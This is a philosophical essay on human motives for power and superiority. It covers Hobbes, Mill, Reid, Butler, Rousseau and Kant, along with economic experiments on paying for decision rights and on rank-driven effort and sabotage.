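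Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett suggested in 2015 that some helping is habitual or innate and does not come from an ultimate desire. A man who always holds doors open may do it without wanting anything in particular. If they are right, egoism is false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But egoism as defined here is a claim about people's ultimate motives, so an act with no ultimate motive is not a counterexample.

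The experiments are also weak evidence of how often people are altruistic outside the laboratory. Kavka's predominant egoism allows for small sacrifices, and he could point out that students who were willing to take mild shocks for Elaine became much more selfish when the shocks were severe.

Batson also did not try to find out whether people have one self-regarding motive or several. He treated comfort, a good reputation and a clear conscience as benefits to the helper, which was all he needed to compare them with concern for someone else. Suppose a student agrees to meet Janet only to win the experimenter's good opinion. She might want his good opinion because it will make her happy, or for its own sake. She would have no reason to agree in secret in either case, so we could not tell which by using a sealed envelope. To find out, an experimenter would have to let her choose between being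 admired and being happy.

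## Power wanted as a means and power wanted for itself

Batson tested people's motives for helping by giving them another way to get the benefits. The same method can help show why people want power, but first we need to know what benefits power brings. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means to obtain some future apparent good". He called the good "apparent" because people can be wrong about what will benefit them. He counted strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers, and riches, reputation and friends as powers that people acquire and then use to acquire more power.

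On this definition, power is useful by its nature, so anyone who wants anything has a reason to want some power. It is less obvious why people who already have plenty would want more. Hobbes attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". In *Of the Difference of Manners*, he argued that people seek more power because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have, and not only because they hope for some greater delight or cannot be content with moderate power.

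Suppose a farmer has enough land to feed her family and a fence that keeps out thieves. If her neighbour hires ten armed men, the fence no longer protects her. She may then hire armed men of her own, although she still wants only to feed her family and keep what she has.

Hobbes thought that kings do the same on a larger scale, securing their power at home by laws and abroad by wars. Once their power is secure, some want fame from new conquests, but others want ease and pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. A king who then turns to pleasure or art probably did not want power only for its own sake.

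Hobbes did not think everyone was like this king. In the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he wrote that some people enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, a pleasure he called glory, and pursue conquest further than their security requires. Others would happily live within modest bounds. But they cannot survive for long beside such people if they only defend themselves, so a few people who love power can make everyone else seek it.

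### Two neighbours

Suppose Anna and Ben farm neighbouring land in a place with no police. Each must decide whether to buy weapons without knowing what the other will do. Anna is contented, meaning she does not want Ben's land and gets no pleasure from being armed. The numbers measure how good each outcome would be for her.

| | Ben stays unarmed | Ben arms |
|---|---|---|
| Anna stays unarmed | 3 | −4 |
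| Anna arms | 2 | 1 |

Anna would most like both of them to stay unarmed. Weapons cost money, so she does slightly worse if she alone buys them, and worse still if they both do. But if Ben alone is armed, she may lose her farm.

Let *p* be the probability that Ben arms. Anna can then work out what to expect from each choice:

- If she stays unarmed, she can expect 3(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, which is 3 − 7*p*.
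- If she arms, she can expect 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 2 − *p*.

Arming is better for her when 2 − *p* is greater than 3 − 7*p*, which is when *p* is greater than one sixth. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that Ben will arm, she expects 1.6 from staying unarmed and 1.8 from arming. So she arms, even though she thinks Ben is four times as likely to stay unarmed as to arm.

Fear of other people's fear makes this worse. Suppose Anna believes that one neighbour in ten loves conquest and will arm whatever she does. That alone would not make her arm. But if she also believes that one in ten of the peaceful neighbours will arm because they are afraid of her, the chance that Ben will arm is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19 per cent, which is more than the one sixth needed to make her arm. If Ben is peaceful and reasons the same way, they both arm and each gets 1, when they could each have had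 3.

Anna's decision depends on how much she has to lose. If a strong wall reduced her loss from 4 to 1, she would arm only if the chance that Ben would arm was more than one third. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone in awe. In this example, a sovereign could protect Anna if she were unarmed and punish Ben if he attacked, so that neither had much to fear.

Anna's estimate of the danger may also change with experience. Quintaneiro (2023), in *A Revised Hobbesian Argument for Conflict Among Humans*, quotes Kavka's point that people predict what others will do from their past behavior, so even timid people would eventually stop being afraid if nobody ever fought. After twenty peaceful years, Anna might put the chance that Ben will arm well below one sixth. Quintaneiro rejects Hobbes's premise that, without a state, nobody trusts anyone else to keep agreements, and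 thinks a similar argument works better for groups than for individuals. These objections limit how often people have good reason to arm out of fear, but when they do, contented people will seek power.

### What the pursuit of power shows

Suppose a third farmer, Carl, likes having power, so being armed is worth 2 more to him than to Anna. If Ben is unarmed, Carl gets 4 from arming and 3 from staying unarmed, and if Ben is armed, Carl gets 3 from arming and −4 from staying unarmed. He will therefore arm whatever he expects Ben to do. But someone who sees that both Anna and Carl have bought weapons can't tell which of them likes power.

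Suppose one farmer in ten is like Carl. In a frightened district, where nine in ten of the contented farmers also arm, only about 11 per cent of armed farmers love power, so we learn almost nothing about a farmer's motives from seeing that he is armed. In a safe district, where only one in ten of the contented farmers arm, about 53 per cent of armed farmers love power. The pursuit of power is much better evidence of a love of power when people have little to fear.

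The same applies to less violent rivalries. A head of department may fight for a larger budget because she enjoys controlling money, or because she expects other departments to take hers if she doesn't. To find out which, the company could guarantee her present budget for five years. If she stopped fighting, she had probably only been defending herself. If she carried on, she might love power, but she might also want the money for a project she cares about.

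*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes a passage from Russell's 1938 book *Power* that suggests another way to tell the two motives apart. Someone who wants power as a means first wants something else, such as to see a law passed, and then seeks the power to achieve it. Someone who wants power as an end "will choose his objective by the possibility of securing it". Russell's example was a politician who adopts whichever programme seems most likely to bring him success. Such a politician does not care much about the programme, but he may want fame or a salary rather than power.

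### How a means can become an end

People who first want power for what it can get them may go on wanting it when they no longer need it. Misers are the usual example of this change. A young man saves because he wants a house and a comfortable old age. At eighty he has both, but he still hates to spend anything and enjoys counting his money.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill explained this change by association in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money has no more appeal in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles, but we use it to get so many things we want that the thought of having it becomes pleasant. Mill observed that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing even as we lose interest in what money buys.

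Mill gave nearly the same account of power and fame. He thought that, unlike money, they also bring some immediate pleasure that at least seems to belong to them naturally, but that their strongest natural attraction is how much they help us get other things. For example, a woman may become a mayor because she wants to build a library. Her authority also helps her repair the roads and find her friends a place to meet, and after ten years she may want to stay in office even if she has nothing left to build. Mill thought that in some people a desire of this kind becomes stronger than all their others.

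Mill was trying to show that happiness is the only thing people want as an end, so he said that power becomes part of a person's happiness. He therefore conceded less than he first seems to. But he also said that having power makes the person happy, or that he thinks it would. This does not fit a mayor who knows that her office makes her miserable and still wants to keep it. She wants it for its own sake, but not as part of her happiness in Mill's sense.

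Some misers may not have undergone the change Mill describes. An old man who once lost everything in a bank failure may hoard money because he fears another one. In that case he is more like Anna than Carl, and would spend more freely if he felt safe. Others may save out of habit, without wanting anything further. Fear or habit could also explain why an official clings to office.

In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought the desire for power was an original part of human nature, like the desires for esteem and knowledge, and did not need to develop out of other desires. He distinguished these desires from appetites such as hunger, which come with a particular uneasy feeling and go away for a few hours once satisfied.

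Reid observed that a newcomer to a herd of cattle must fight the others until it has a settled rank, after which it gives way to the stronger animals and dominates the weaker ones. He thought the crew of a warship behaves in much the same way. The animal is unlikely to have worked out the advantages of rank, but it might be fighting out of fear or because the others stand between it and the food. Reid's example is also mainly about rank, which he did not separate sharply from power.

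Reid and Mill disagree about where the desire for power comes from. If Reid is right, people who had never gained anything from having power could still want it. A toddler who insists on pressing the lift button herself, and cries if her father presses it, seems to want to control the lift without expecting any further reward. This suggests that people enjoy having an effect on things from an early age, but it is weak evidence of an original desire for power over others, because the toddler is controlling a machine rather than a person. Both philosophers accept that an adult may want power when it is no longer useful to her for anything else.

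### Paying for the right to decide

Economists have tested whether people want power for itself by removing its material benefits and seeing whether people will still pay for it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, did this in two stages. They first paired each "principal" with an "agent". The principal could keep the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let the agent decide. More effort made the project more likely to succeed, but whoever decided had to pay for the effort.

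The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent for which she would give up control. If she cared only about the results, she should have been indifferent, at that level of effort, between keeping control and giving it up. The experimenters then turned each option into a lottery with the same chances and payments as that option, but with nothing for her to decide. They asked her what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each lottery.

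Suppose that a principal valued the lottery based on keeping control at 100 and the one based on giving it up at 115. In the first stage, she had treated the two outcomes as equally good, so keeping control must have been worth 15 to her beyond its results. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of people valued control this way. But their experiment could not show why. Principals might have enjoyed deciding what the agent would earn, or they might have disliked having the agent decide what they themselves would earn.

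Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, tried to isolate the enjoyment of deciding what someone else earns. In their Power Game, player A could either accept $12.30 for herself and $12.30 for player B, or pay a price that varied by round, up to $2, for the right to give B any amount from nothing to $16.30. B had no control over A's earnings. All 288 students made decisions as if they were player A, and never learned which player they really were.

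A student might pay because she wants B to earn a particular amount. To rule this out, Pikulina and Tergiman later offered the students the same outcomes as fixed choices. Suppose a student paid $1 and gave B $5. She would later choose between $11.30 for herself with $5 for B, and $12.30 for each of them. If she had paid because she wanted B to have only $5, she should choose that outcome again. If she now preferred $12.30 each, she had paid for the right to choose B's earnings, not for the amount itself.

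When students had paid for an outcome in the first part, they refused to pay the same price for it again 55.3 per cent of the time. Pikulina and Tergiman classified the 178 students who had a clear maximum price in both parts.

| What the student would pay for | Share of the 178 students |
|---|---|
| Neither the right to choose nor a particular outcome | 47.8% |
| The right to choose B's earnings, but not a particular outcome | 27.5% |
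| A particular outcome, with nothing extra for choosing it | 11.2% |
| A particular outcome, and more for choosing it | 4.5% |
| Other patterns, including disliking power | 9.1% |

Students in the second group would pay $1.08 on average, or about 9 per cent of what they could have kept. They seemed to care little about how much B earned. They gave B $9.91 on average, and the same student often gave quite different amounts in different rounds. By contrast, students who would pay for a particular outcome nearly always gave B the full $16.30.

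The students in the second group who paid seem to have wanted to decide another person's earnings themselves, rather than just to have more options. When Pikulina and Tergiman replaced B with a charity but kept the same range of amounts to choose from, hardly anyone would pay only for the right to choose. Almost nobody would pay when a computer would pick B's earnings at random, either. When they lowered the most that B could receive to $12.30, a similar share of students still paid, but they paid less.

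*Allure of Power* (2025) describes a later version of the game that separates three attractions of power: deciding how much each person gets, having discretion, and receiving recognition. It also measures how often people buy power and then don't use it. Such purchases would be especially hard to explain as attempts to achieve a particular result.

The experiments give good evidence that some people want power for more than the money or safety it brings, but they do not show that power is an ultimate motive. A student who pays a dollar to choose a stranger's earnings may simply expect to enjoy choosing. Economists would call the value of power to her "intrinsic" because she gets no material benefit, but a psychological hedonist would say that she wants power only as a means to pleasure. Paying as little as a dollar also does not show that anyone would sacrifice a marriage or a career for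 power.

### Freedom from other people

People who seek powerful positions may want to be free from other people's control more than they want to control anyone. A promotion often brings both a larger staff and fewer people who can give you orders, so someone who hates having a boss has a reason to seek promotion.

Joris Lammers and three colleagues tested this idea in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016). In nine studies, they distinguished power experienced as influence over others from power experienced as autonomy. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence did not predict how much people wanted it. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for more power, but gaining influence did not.

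If this is right, many ambitious employees seek power over others only because their workplace gives freedom to the people at the top, and they would stop seeking promotion if they could work without supervision. They might want that freedom for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as getting home in time for dinner.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) also provides evidence against a widespread desire for power over others. In experiments in France and Japan, people placed significant value on having control, but the only significant motive was self-reliance. The experimenters found no significant role for a desire for power or for independence from others.

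The experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz is a more direct test, because nobody else could affect what the participants earned. They recruited 1,800 people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Portugal, Poland and Mexico, and asked each to choose how to divide points between two strangers. The first option gave the strangers 2,000 points each. The second option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that the experimenters varied until the participant was indifferent between the two options.

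Suppose a participant was indifferent between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one 3,000 and the other 1,500. Gomez-Martinez and Herz then matched her with two new strangers and asked whether she would pay to choose between these options herself or let somebody else choose. She had no reason to care which option the other person chose, and the choice could not affect her own payment. If she paid, she must have wanted to be the one who decided.

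Gomez-Martinez and Herz could find a point of indifference for 1,514 of the participants. Of these, 41.4 per cent would pay to choose, 39.8 per cent would pay nothing, and 18.8 per cent would give up money to avoid choosing. Those willing to pay would give up an average of 8.2 per cent of their 2,000 points, or about 14 pence. The average for all participants was 2.5 per cent, and it was more than three times as high in Mexico as in the United States.

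Some people may have paid because they still cared which option the strangers got, since the experimenters had not found the exact point at which they were indifferent. But when Gomez-Martinez and Herz looked only at the 1,005 people whose choices in the first part were fully consistent, the average fell slightly, from 49.9 points to 43.9.

A desire to keep others from controlling one's earnings cannot explain these results. A participant might still have disliked handing over a decision she thought of as hers. That dislike is closer to self-reliance than to a love of power, but it differs from wanting to be free from other people, since nobody was going to control her.

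These findings are compatible with those of Lammers and his colleagues. An employee could be willing to pay 14 pence to decide what strangers earn and still want a promotion mainly to get away from her boss. The payment experiments show that some people value power over others even when it does not bring them freedom, but not that this is why most people want powerful jobs.

### The power motive in psychology

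Psychologists have tried to measure how strongly different people want power in general. David McClelland and David Winter thought people might not know or admit their own motives, so instead of relying on direct questions, they showed people pictures, such as one of a ship's captain talking to another man, and asked them to write a short story about each.

Trained scorers then looked for signs of a concern with power, such as characters who threaten or persuade others, give help nobody asked for, provoke strong emotions, or worry about their reputation. Someone who writes that the captain is ordering the other man to turn the ship around would score higher than someone who writes that the two men are old friends discussing the weather.

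Winter developed the scoring partly by seeing what people wrote after something had made them think about power. He showed some students a film of John F. Kennedy's inauguration and compared their stories with those of students who had watched a film unrelated to power. If a theme was more common among the students who had watched the inauguration, he had some reason to count it as a sign of the power motive.

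The scores predict some behaviour. In *The Power Motive* (1973), Winter reported that students with high scores were more likely to hold office in student organisations and to own prestigious possessions. McClelland and Richard Boyatzis (1982) studied managers at the American telephone company AT&T who had written stories when they joined. After eight and sixteen years, those with at least moderate power motivation, a low need for close relationships and a tendency towards self-restraint had, on average, risen further than the others.

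This held only for managers in non-technical jobs. Because it concerned a combination of traits, it does not show that wanting power is enough to make a manager successful. A manager who wants power but cannot restrain himself may shout at his staff and never get promoted.

Researchers also use questionnaires to ask people more directly whether they like to influence others or be in charge. In 2014 Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss pooled many studies and found that scores from the questionnaires and the stories were barely correlated. Perhaps the stories reveal motives that people don't recognise in themselves, and the questionnaires record how people like to think of themselves. But the weak correlation also makes it harder to be sure that either method measures the desire for power.

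Gomez-Martinez and Herz gave their participants a power questionnaire based on McClelland's work. People who would pay to choose scored higher on it than those who would not. But once the researchers controlled for country, age, income, education and personality, people's scores were no longer significantly linked to how much they would pay. The researchers suggest that the questionnaire may mix a desire for power itself with a desire for what power brings, such as status and prestige.

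The stories have the same limitation. A woman who writes about characters persuading a council may enjoy persuading people, or she may have spent the last year trying to get a bridge built. Her score may help us predict that she will run for office. To find out whether she wants power for its own sake, we would also need to know if she would still seek it once the bridge was built.

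## The desire for superiority and whether competition is needed to excite it

Someone who wants superiority wants to rank above other people, and one person can rise in a ranking only if someone else falls. If a conductor ranks ten violinists from first to tenth, a player who climbs three places pushes three others down one place each, even if all ten have improved. They might still all be content if they cared about different rankings, with one wanting the finest tone and another the most solos.

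### Glory and the race

Hobbes used "glory" to mean the pleasure of thinking one's own power greater than a rival's. He noted in the *Elements* that people call this passion pride if they dislike it and a just valuation of oneself if they like it.

Hobbes included a rival in the definition because one man's power resists another's, and equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. He concluded that power is simply the excess of one person's power over another's. In a tug of war between equally strong teams, the rope does not move, and strength helps a team only if it has more than the other. If all power were like this, wanting power and wanting superiority would be the same desire. But much power, such as a farmer's ability to grow wheat for her family, meets no opposition. The general definition of power in *Leviathan*, as present means to a future good, does not mention a comparison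 with others.

Hobbes compared life to a race with no other goal "but being foremost", and he defined most of the passions in terms of that race. Glory is looking at the runners behind, and humility is looking at those in front. Emulation is trying to overtake the next runner, and envy is bringing him down. Misery is being passed continually, and felicity is continually "to out-go the next before".

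On that last description, a runner who led from the start would have glory but not felicity, because he would have nobody to pass. Hobbes thought that people with nobody left to pass turn to another pursuit, as Nero did to music, if they think themselves behind anyone in any kind of power. *Leviathan* explains endless ambition differently, by people's need for more power to protect what they have. Someone who wanted only protection would have no reason to mind that others were better musicians.

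Hobbes didn't intend the race literally, as a claim that people have only one ultimate motive, since the same book describes people who live for food and ease and care little for honour. But he gave superiority a much larger part in human life there than in his later works. Slomp (1998), in *From genus to species*, argues that his idea of glory stayed essentially the same throughout his life while its place among the passions changed. On her account, glory in the earlier works is the ultimate motive of most people, if not all, and the other passions are forms of it. In *Leviathan* and *De Homine*, it is one passion among several, and no other passion takes its central place.

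The thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan* fits this account. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel there. Competition makes people fight for gain, distrust for safety, and glory for reputation. A man who draws his sword over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" wants people to stop undervaluing him, but a man who steals his neighbour's cattle may want only the cattle. If glory were still the general motive, we would have to say that the thief was really trying to get ahead of his neighbour.

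Even someone who resorts to violence may not want superiority as such. Hobbes wrote that everyone expects his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, which sounds like a demand to be valued accurately. But he also thought that almost all men believe themselves wiser than everyone else, apart from a few whom they admire or who agree with them. If ten people each think they are the wisest in the room and insist that the others agree, at most one can be satisfied.

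Superiority can also be useful. Mattos (2026), in *Recognition and glory in Thomas Hobbes*, distinguishes honour, which is the value other people put on a man's power, from glory, which is his satisfaction in it, and argues that pursuing glory is a way of acquiring power. A man with a reputation for winning fights may seldom have to fight, because others give way to him. This explains why a frightened man would want others to think him superior, but not why he would still care about his rank when he was safe, or when nobody else knew of it. Nor does a desire for safety explain why someone would fight a duel over a smile, since the duel usually puts him in more danger than the smile did.

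Luban (2016), in *Pride and Order*, argues that a preoccupation with rank was typical of early modern thought. Luban thinks that Hobbes, Bernard Mandeville and Adam Smith saw people as all too social, and so fixated on their standing that they neglected what seemed to be their interests. The usual history instead holds that these writers began from isolated individuals who each pursue their own interests. In Luban's view, self-interest was less a description of how people behave than a proposal for how they might behave better. Two merchants who want to be rich can both gain by trading, but if each wants to be richer than the other, they cannot both succeed.

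If Luban is right, "egoism" has covered two quite different motives: self-interest and the desire for superiority. A man who ruins himself to keep a grander carriage than his neighbour's is not acting for his neighbour's sake, but a sensible friend who cared about his welfare would tell him to sell the carriage.

### Emulation and envy

Hobbes defined emulation as grief at seeing a rival ahead, together with the hope of equalling or passing him by one's own ability. He defined envy as the same grief joined with pleasure at the thought of some misfortune happening to the rival. Butler defined emulation as wanting, and hoping for, "equality with, or superiority over" the people we measure ourselves against. He thought it need not involve any grief beyond the lack in every desire, though he admitted that this lack could be strong enough to cause great grief. Envy, for Butler, is the desire to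 reach the same position by bringing the others down. He concluded that emulation and envy have exactly the same end, and that mischief is only the envious person's means to it.

Suppose two apprentices have fallen behind a third. One practises in the evenings, and the other loosens the bolts on the third's lathe. On Butler's view, both want to be level with their rival or ahead of him. We could test this by offering the second apprentice an easy way to get ahead without touching the lathe. Butler held that even the most immoral people would choose innocent means if these were as easy and effective, so he would expect the apprentice to leave the bolts alone. If the apprentice took the offer and loosened them anyway, he would seem to want his rival's harm for its own sake, or perhaps to be taking revenge for something.

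Butler's definition of emulation includes the desire for equality as well as superiority. The difference matters because two friends who want only to keep up with each other can both succeed, but they cannot both be ahead. The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart left out the word "equality" when he quoted Butler's definition, and treated emulation as the desire for superiority alone. Reid had classed emulation among the malevolent affections. Stewart objected that ill will often accompanies the desire to excel but is not part of it. He argued that close friends could conceivably compete without ill will, although he thought this was rare.

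James Beattie, another Scottish philosopher, suggested some questions for anyone who believes his emulation is generous. Does he like his friends less now that they have become his competitors? Does he enjoy hearing others disparage them? Does he wish they had less merit, so that he could surpass them more easily?

Philosophers still disagree about whether there is a harmless kind of envy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* describes a view on which real envy always includes some desire for the rival to lose his advantage. On this view, an envious person is troubled by the gap between himself and his rival, and he can close it by either "outdoing or undoing" the rival's advantage. He may be too decent to do any harm, and may sincerely believe that he does not want to. But if he envies a friend's prize and the friend loses it, he feels better and has less ambition to win one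 himself.

Someone who only wants what another person has will not react this way. Suppose a woman wants a convertible like her neighbour's. If the neighbour sells it and the woman still wants one as much as before, she never cared about the gap between them. If she loses interest as soon as it is gone, the car mattered to her at least partly because it put her neighbour ahead.

### The competition argument

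If ambition can fade when a rival falls back, perhaps it depends on having rivals in the first place. The argument that competition is needed to excite the desire for superiority has four premises:

1. Superiority is a relation between a person and others.
2. So nobody can want superiority without having others in mind.
3. Competition provides rivals, and also a measure, such as a time, a score or a salary, that shows who is ahead.
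4. Nothing else provides these.

It follows that without competition, the desire for superiority stays dormant.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, and readers are most likely to overlook it. The conclusion can be read in three ways. On a conceptual reading, wanting superiority makes no sense without a rival. On a causal reading, people are disposed to want superiority, and competition awakens that desire. On a practical reading, a society must keep people competing to get much effort from them. Someone can accept any one of these readings and reject the other two.

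### Whether the desire makes sense without a rival

The first two premises are true. We cannot describe a person's desire for superiority without mentioning someone for her to be superior to. But she need only have others in mind, and they need not be competing with her. A composer may want to surpass Bach, who is dead and so not competing with her. A shipwreck survivor alone on an island could train to run faster than anyone else ever has.

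The people someone feels superior to need not exist. Hobbes described people who read a romance and imagine themselves performing the hero's deeds, a pleasure he called vain glory. He compared them to the fly in the fable, which sits on the axle of a moving carriage and admires the dust it thinks it is raising. He thought such daydreams produce no effort, so they are not a good model of ambition. But they suggest that people can enjoy the thought of their own superiority without competing.

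Hobbes went further in his account of laughter, which he called a "sudden glory". He thought we laugh when we suddenly notice some superiority in ourselves by comparison with other people's weaknesses "or with our own formerly". A man who finds a solemn love poem he wrote at sixteen may laugh because he now knows better. On this account, he feels superior to his younger self without comparing himself with anyone else.

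It seems better to treat the desire to surpass one's former self as pleasure in improvement. Everyone can surpass their former selves at the same time, without anyone having to lose. A runner who wants only to beat her own best time has no reason to hope that others run slowly. But she does show that a person can measure success, and care about it intensely, without a rival.

Some kinds of superiority need a living opponent. Hobbes thought that revenge aims at triumph, not death, because nobody can triumph over the dead. When a prisoner killed himself, the emperor Tiberius is supposed to have asked, "Hath he escaped me?" Tiberius wanted the man to acknowledge his defeat, which he could no longer do. But they were hardly competing, since Tiberius had already imprisoned him.

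Wanting superiority requires a comparison, at least in thought, but not a competition. Often the desire creates the competition. If two sisters each want to be the better pianist, that desire makes them rivals, even if nobody has ever entered them in a contest.

### Whether competition awakens the desire

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) gives the best-known account of what causes the desire for superiority. Rousseau distinguished *amour de soi*, a natural concern for one's own preservation, from *amour-propre*, the desire for others to rate one highly, and above themselves. He imagined that the earliest humans lived mostly alone. Such a person would want food and rest but, with no one but himself to observe his life, would not think about where he ranked.

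Rousseau thought this changed when people settled near one another:

1. Families built huts close together, and neighbours began to meet.
2. They gathered to sing and dance, and began to look at one another.
3. Each of them noticed who sang or danced best, and who was the strongest or the most handsome.
4. Everyone then wanted to be looked at too, and public esteem acquired a value.
5. Vanity and contempt followed on one side, and shame and envy on the other.

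He accused Hobbes of giving people in a state of nature passions that they could have acquired only in society.

The story is conjecture, as Rousseau admitted. Nobody has observed adults who grew up without other people and were otherwise normal, so we can't check whether they would lack the desire for rank. But even if he was right, the story does not support the competition argument as it stands, because the dancers watch and compare before they compete. They start competing because they have come to care how they look.

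Immanuel Kant gave rivalry a more favourable role in a 1784 essay on universal history. He thought people have an "unsocial sociability", meaning that they are drawn to live together but constantly resist one another, because each wants everything to go his own way. This resistance rouses a man from laziness and drives him to seek rank among people he can neither bear nor leave. Without it, Kant thought, people would live like contented shepherds, as mild as their sheep, and their talents would never develop.

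Stewart compared ambition to a horse race. At the start the horses seem playful, as first one leads and then another, and if they run side by side they look sociable. Near the finish they strain every nerve, and some of the winners jostle. He thought political rivalry ends early friendships in much the same way. The comparison supports the claim that competition strengthens the desire to excel, but Stewart did not think competition creates the desire. He called it a universal passion and counted it among the original desires of human nature.

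The desire for superiority can arise without competition. Adam Smith remarked that a man whom sudden good fortune raises above his old friends can be sure that not all their congratulations are sincere. His friends had not competed with him, and if he inherited his money from an uncle they had never met, they had no chance of getting it themselves. They are bothered because he used to be their equal and no longer is. They can see that he is ahead from his new house, just as they could from the result of a competition.

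People also compete without caring about rank. Two couples who bid for the same house may each want only somewhere to live, and the losers will be happy if an identical house next door comes up for sale. Hobbes could therefore separate competition from glory in *Leviathan*. He argued that any two men who desire the same thing "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy" become enemies, and that they mostly want it to keep themselves alive. Such enmity requires scarcity, but it doesn't require either man to want superiority over the other.

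Readers of Smith disagree about how closely rivalry and competition are related. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith wrote that the desire to deserve and obtain credit and rank among our equals is "perhaps, the strongest of all our desires", and that it drives us to seek fortune more than our bodily needs do. Jütten (2023), in *Competition and Justice in Adam Smith*, stresses the competitive side of the desire to better our condition. He contrasts his reading with that of Jonathan Hearn, who separates emulation from competition more sharply.

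Smith's wording leaves room for both a desire for credit and a desire for rank. Credit isn't scarce in the way that rank is, since a town can respect all of its honest shopkeepers. A shopkeeper who wants to deserve her neighbours' respect can be glad that the baker deserves it too, but if she wants them to respect her more than the baker, she has a reason to hope that he loses their respect.

### The number of rivals

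Having more rivals may weaken the desire for superiority, which would be surprising if competition awakens that desire by providing rivals. In 2009, Stephen Garcia and Avishalom Tor reported that average scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, were lower where more people took the test at each venue. This is weak evidence by itself, because places with crowded test halls may differ in many other ways, and the crowding itself may distract people.

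They therefore ran an experiment in which people took an easy quiz and tried to finish it among the fastest 20 per cent. They told some people that the pool had 10 competitors and others that it had 100. Those who believed they were in the smaller pool finished significantly faster, although the proportion of winners was the same in both.

Garcia and Tor explain this by suggesting that people compare themselves with others less when there are more competitors. It is easier to think of nine opponents as individuals one might beat than to think of ninety-nine that way. A club runner may care a lot about beating the four people she trains with, but hardly care whether she finishes 3,012th or 3,013th in a city marathon.

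The odds of winning could also matter, because luck in who else is in the pool has more effect when the pool is small. Suppose that the organisers draw the other contestants at random and everyone works at their usual speed. Someone who is faster than 75 per cent of people will finish in the top 2 of 10 if at most one of the nine others is faster. The chance of this is

0.75⁹ + 9 × 0.25 × 0.75⁸,

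or about 30 per cent. Her chance of finishing in the top 20 of 100 is only about 11 per cent. Someone who is faster than 90 per cent of people has about a 77 per cent chance in the small pool and is almost certain to win in the large one. In the large pool, then, the first might give up and the second might relax, and neither would have to care about comparisons.

Garcia and Tor also found that the number of competitors had a strong effect on people who tend to compare themselves with others, but a weak one on people who don't. This is harder to explain in the same way, because the odds were the same for both. The simpler explanation is that the smaller group gave people who compare themselves more somebody in particular to beat, though perhaps they also think more carefully about their chances.

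If so, the desire to win depends on whether people have rivals they actually compare themselves with, and adding competitors does not always strengthen it. This fits Butler's definition of emulation, which refers only to "others, with whom we compare ourselves".

### Effort and sabotage for unpaid rank

A prize makes it hard to tell whether people want to come first or want the money. In an experiment published in 2014, Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval removed the prize by paying people a flat wage for a task, so neither working harder nor ranking higher earned them more. They compared people who learned their rank with people who did not.

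On average, people worked harder when they learned their rank. This suggests that many of them cared about it, though other explanations are possible. A person might want to know how good she is at the task, and other people's results would help her judge. Or she might be embarrassed to come last in front of an experimenter without wanting to come first.

Charness and his colleagues also let some people pay to improve their rank, either by sabotaging another person's work or by artificially increasing their own recorded performance. Some did so, although a better rank earned them no money. A wish to learn about their own ability cannot explain this, because tampering with a result makes it useless as information.

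These people behaved as Butler's account of envy would predict. When they could reach the same position by bringing somebody else down, some of them chose to do so. They also seem to have wanted something less than real superiority. A violinist who bribes the judges gets the title of best player, but she knows she is not the best. Hobbes distinguished glory based on our experience of our own actions from false glory, which is based on what others say of us. Someone who pays to inflate her score cannot have the first kind, and she knows it. Smith's desire to *deserve* one's rank would not lead anyone to do this either.

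This experiment does not clearly support the claim that competition awakens the desire for superiority. There was no prize to compete for, and telling people their rank was enough to change what they did. Announcing the ranks counts as competition if the word means any comparison that people care about, but then the claim is only that people strive for rank when they care about rank. In the ordinary sense, people compete for something they cannot all have. The only such thing in the experiment was rank itself, and people had to want it already, or at least be disposed to want it, before they could compete for it.

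Most people probably have some disposition to care where they stand, and they act on it more when they are shown a ranking, know whom they are up against, and have a chance of moving up. A formal contest works so well because it provides all three conditions at once, but a family dinner at which a father asks each of his children about their exam results can provide them too.

### Whether people need competition to make an effort

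Kant was describing a benefit of rivalry when he claimed that talents would never develop without it. He compared people to trees in a forest, which compete for air and sunlight and so have to grow tall and straight. A tree that stands alone puts out branches in any direction and grows crooked.

The finding that people work harder when they know their rank gives Kant some support. But Charness and his colleagues also found that performance suffered badly when people could sabotage one another. Suppose publishing a ranking raises each worker's output from 100 units to 110, but each worker then spoils 15 units of someone else's. The firm is left with 95 units per worker, fewer than before the ranking. Whether rivalry is productive depends on how easily rivals can harm one another and whether they want to.

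Reid had made a similar point about a runner who sees someone overtake him. His uneasiness may lead him to run harder, which Reid called honest emulation, or to trip the other man. A sprinter who has to stay in her own lane can win only by running faster, but employees who share files, customers and a manager have many more ways to win, including by hindering one another.

Kant thought that rivalry is beneficial only in a civil society, where laws restrain people from using their freedom to injure each other. So his argument supports rivalry under enforced rules, but gives no reason to think that more rivalry is better. Garcia and Tor's results suggest that a manager who wants more effort might do better to compare ten people with one another than a hundred.

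Charness and his colleagues found that making people feel part of a group reduced sabotage among its members but increased the rivalry between them. This is roughly what Stewart thought could happen between friends, who may want very much to beat each other but not by spoiling each other's work.

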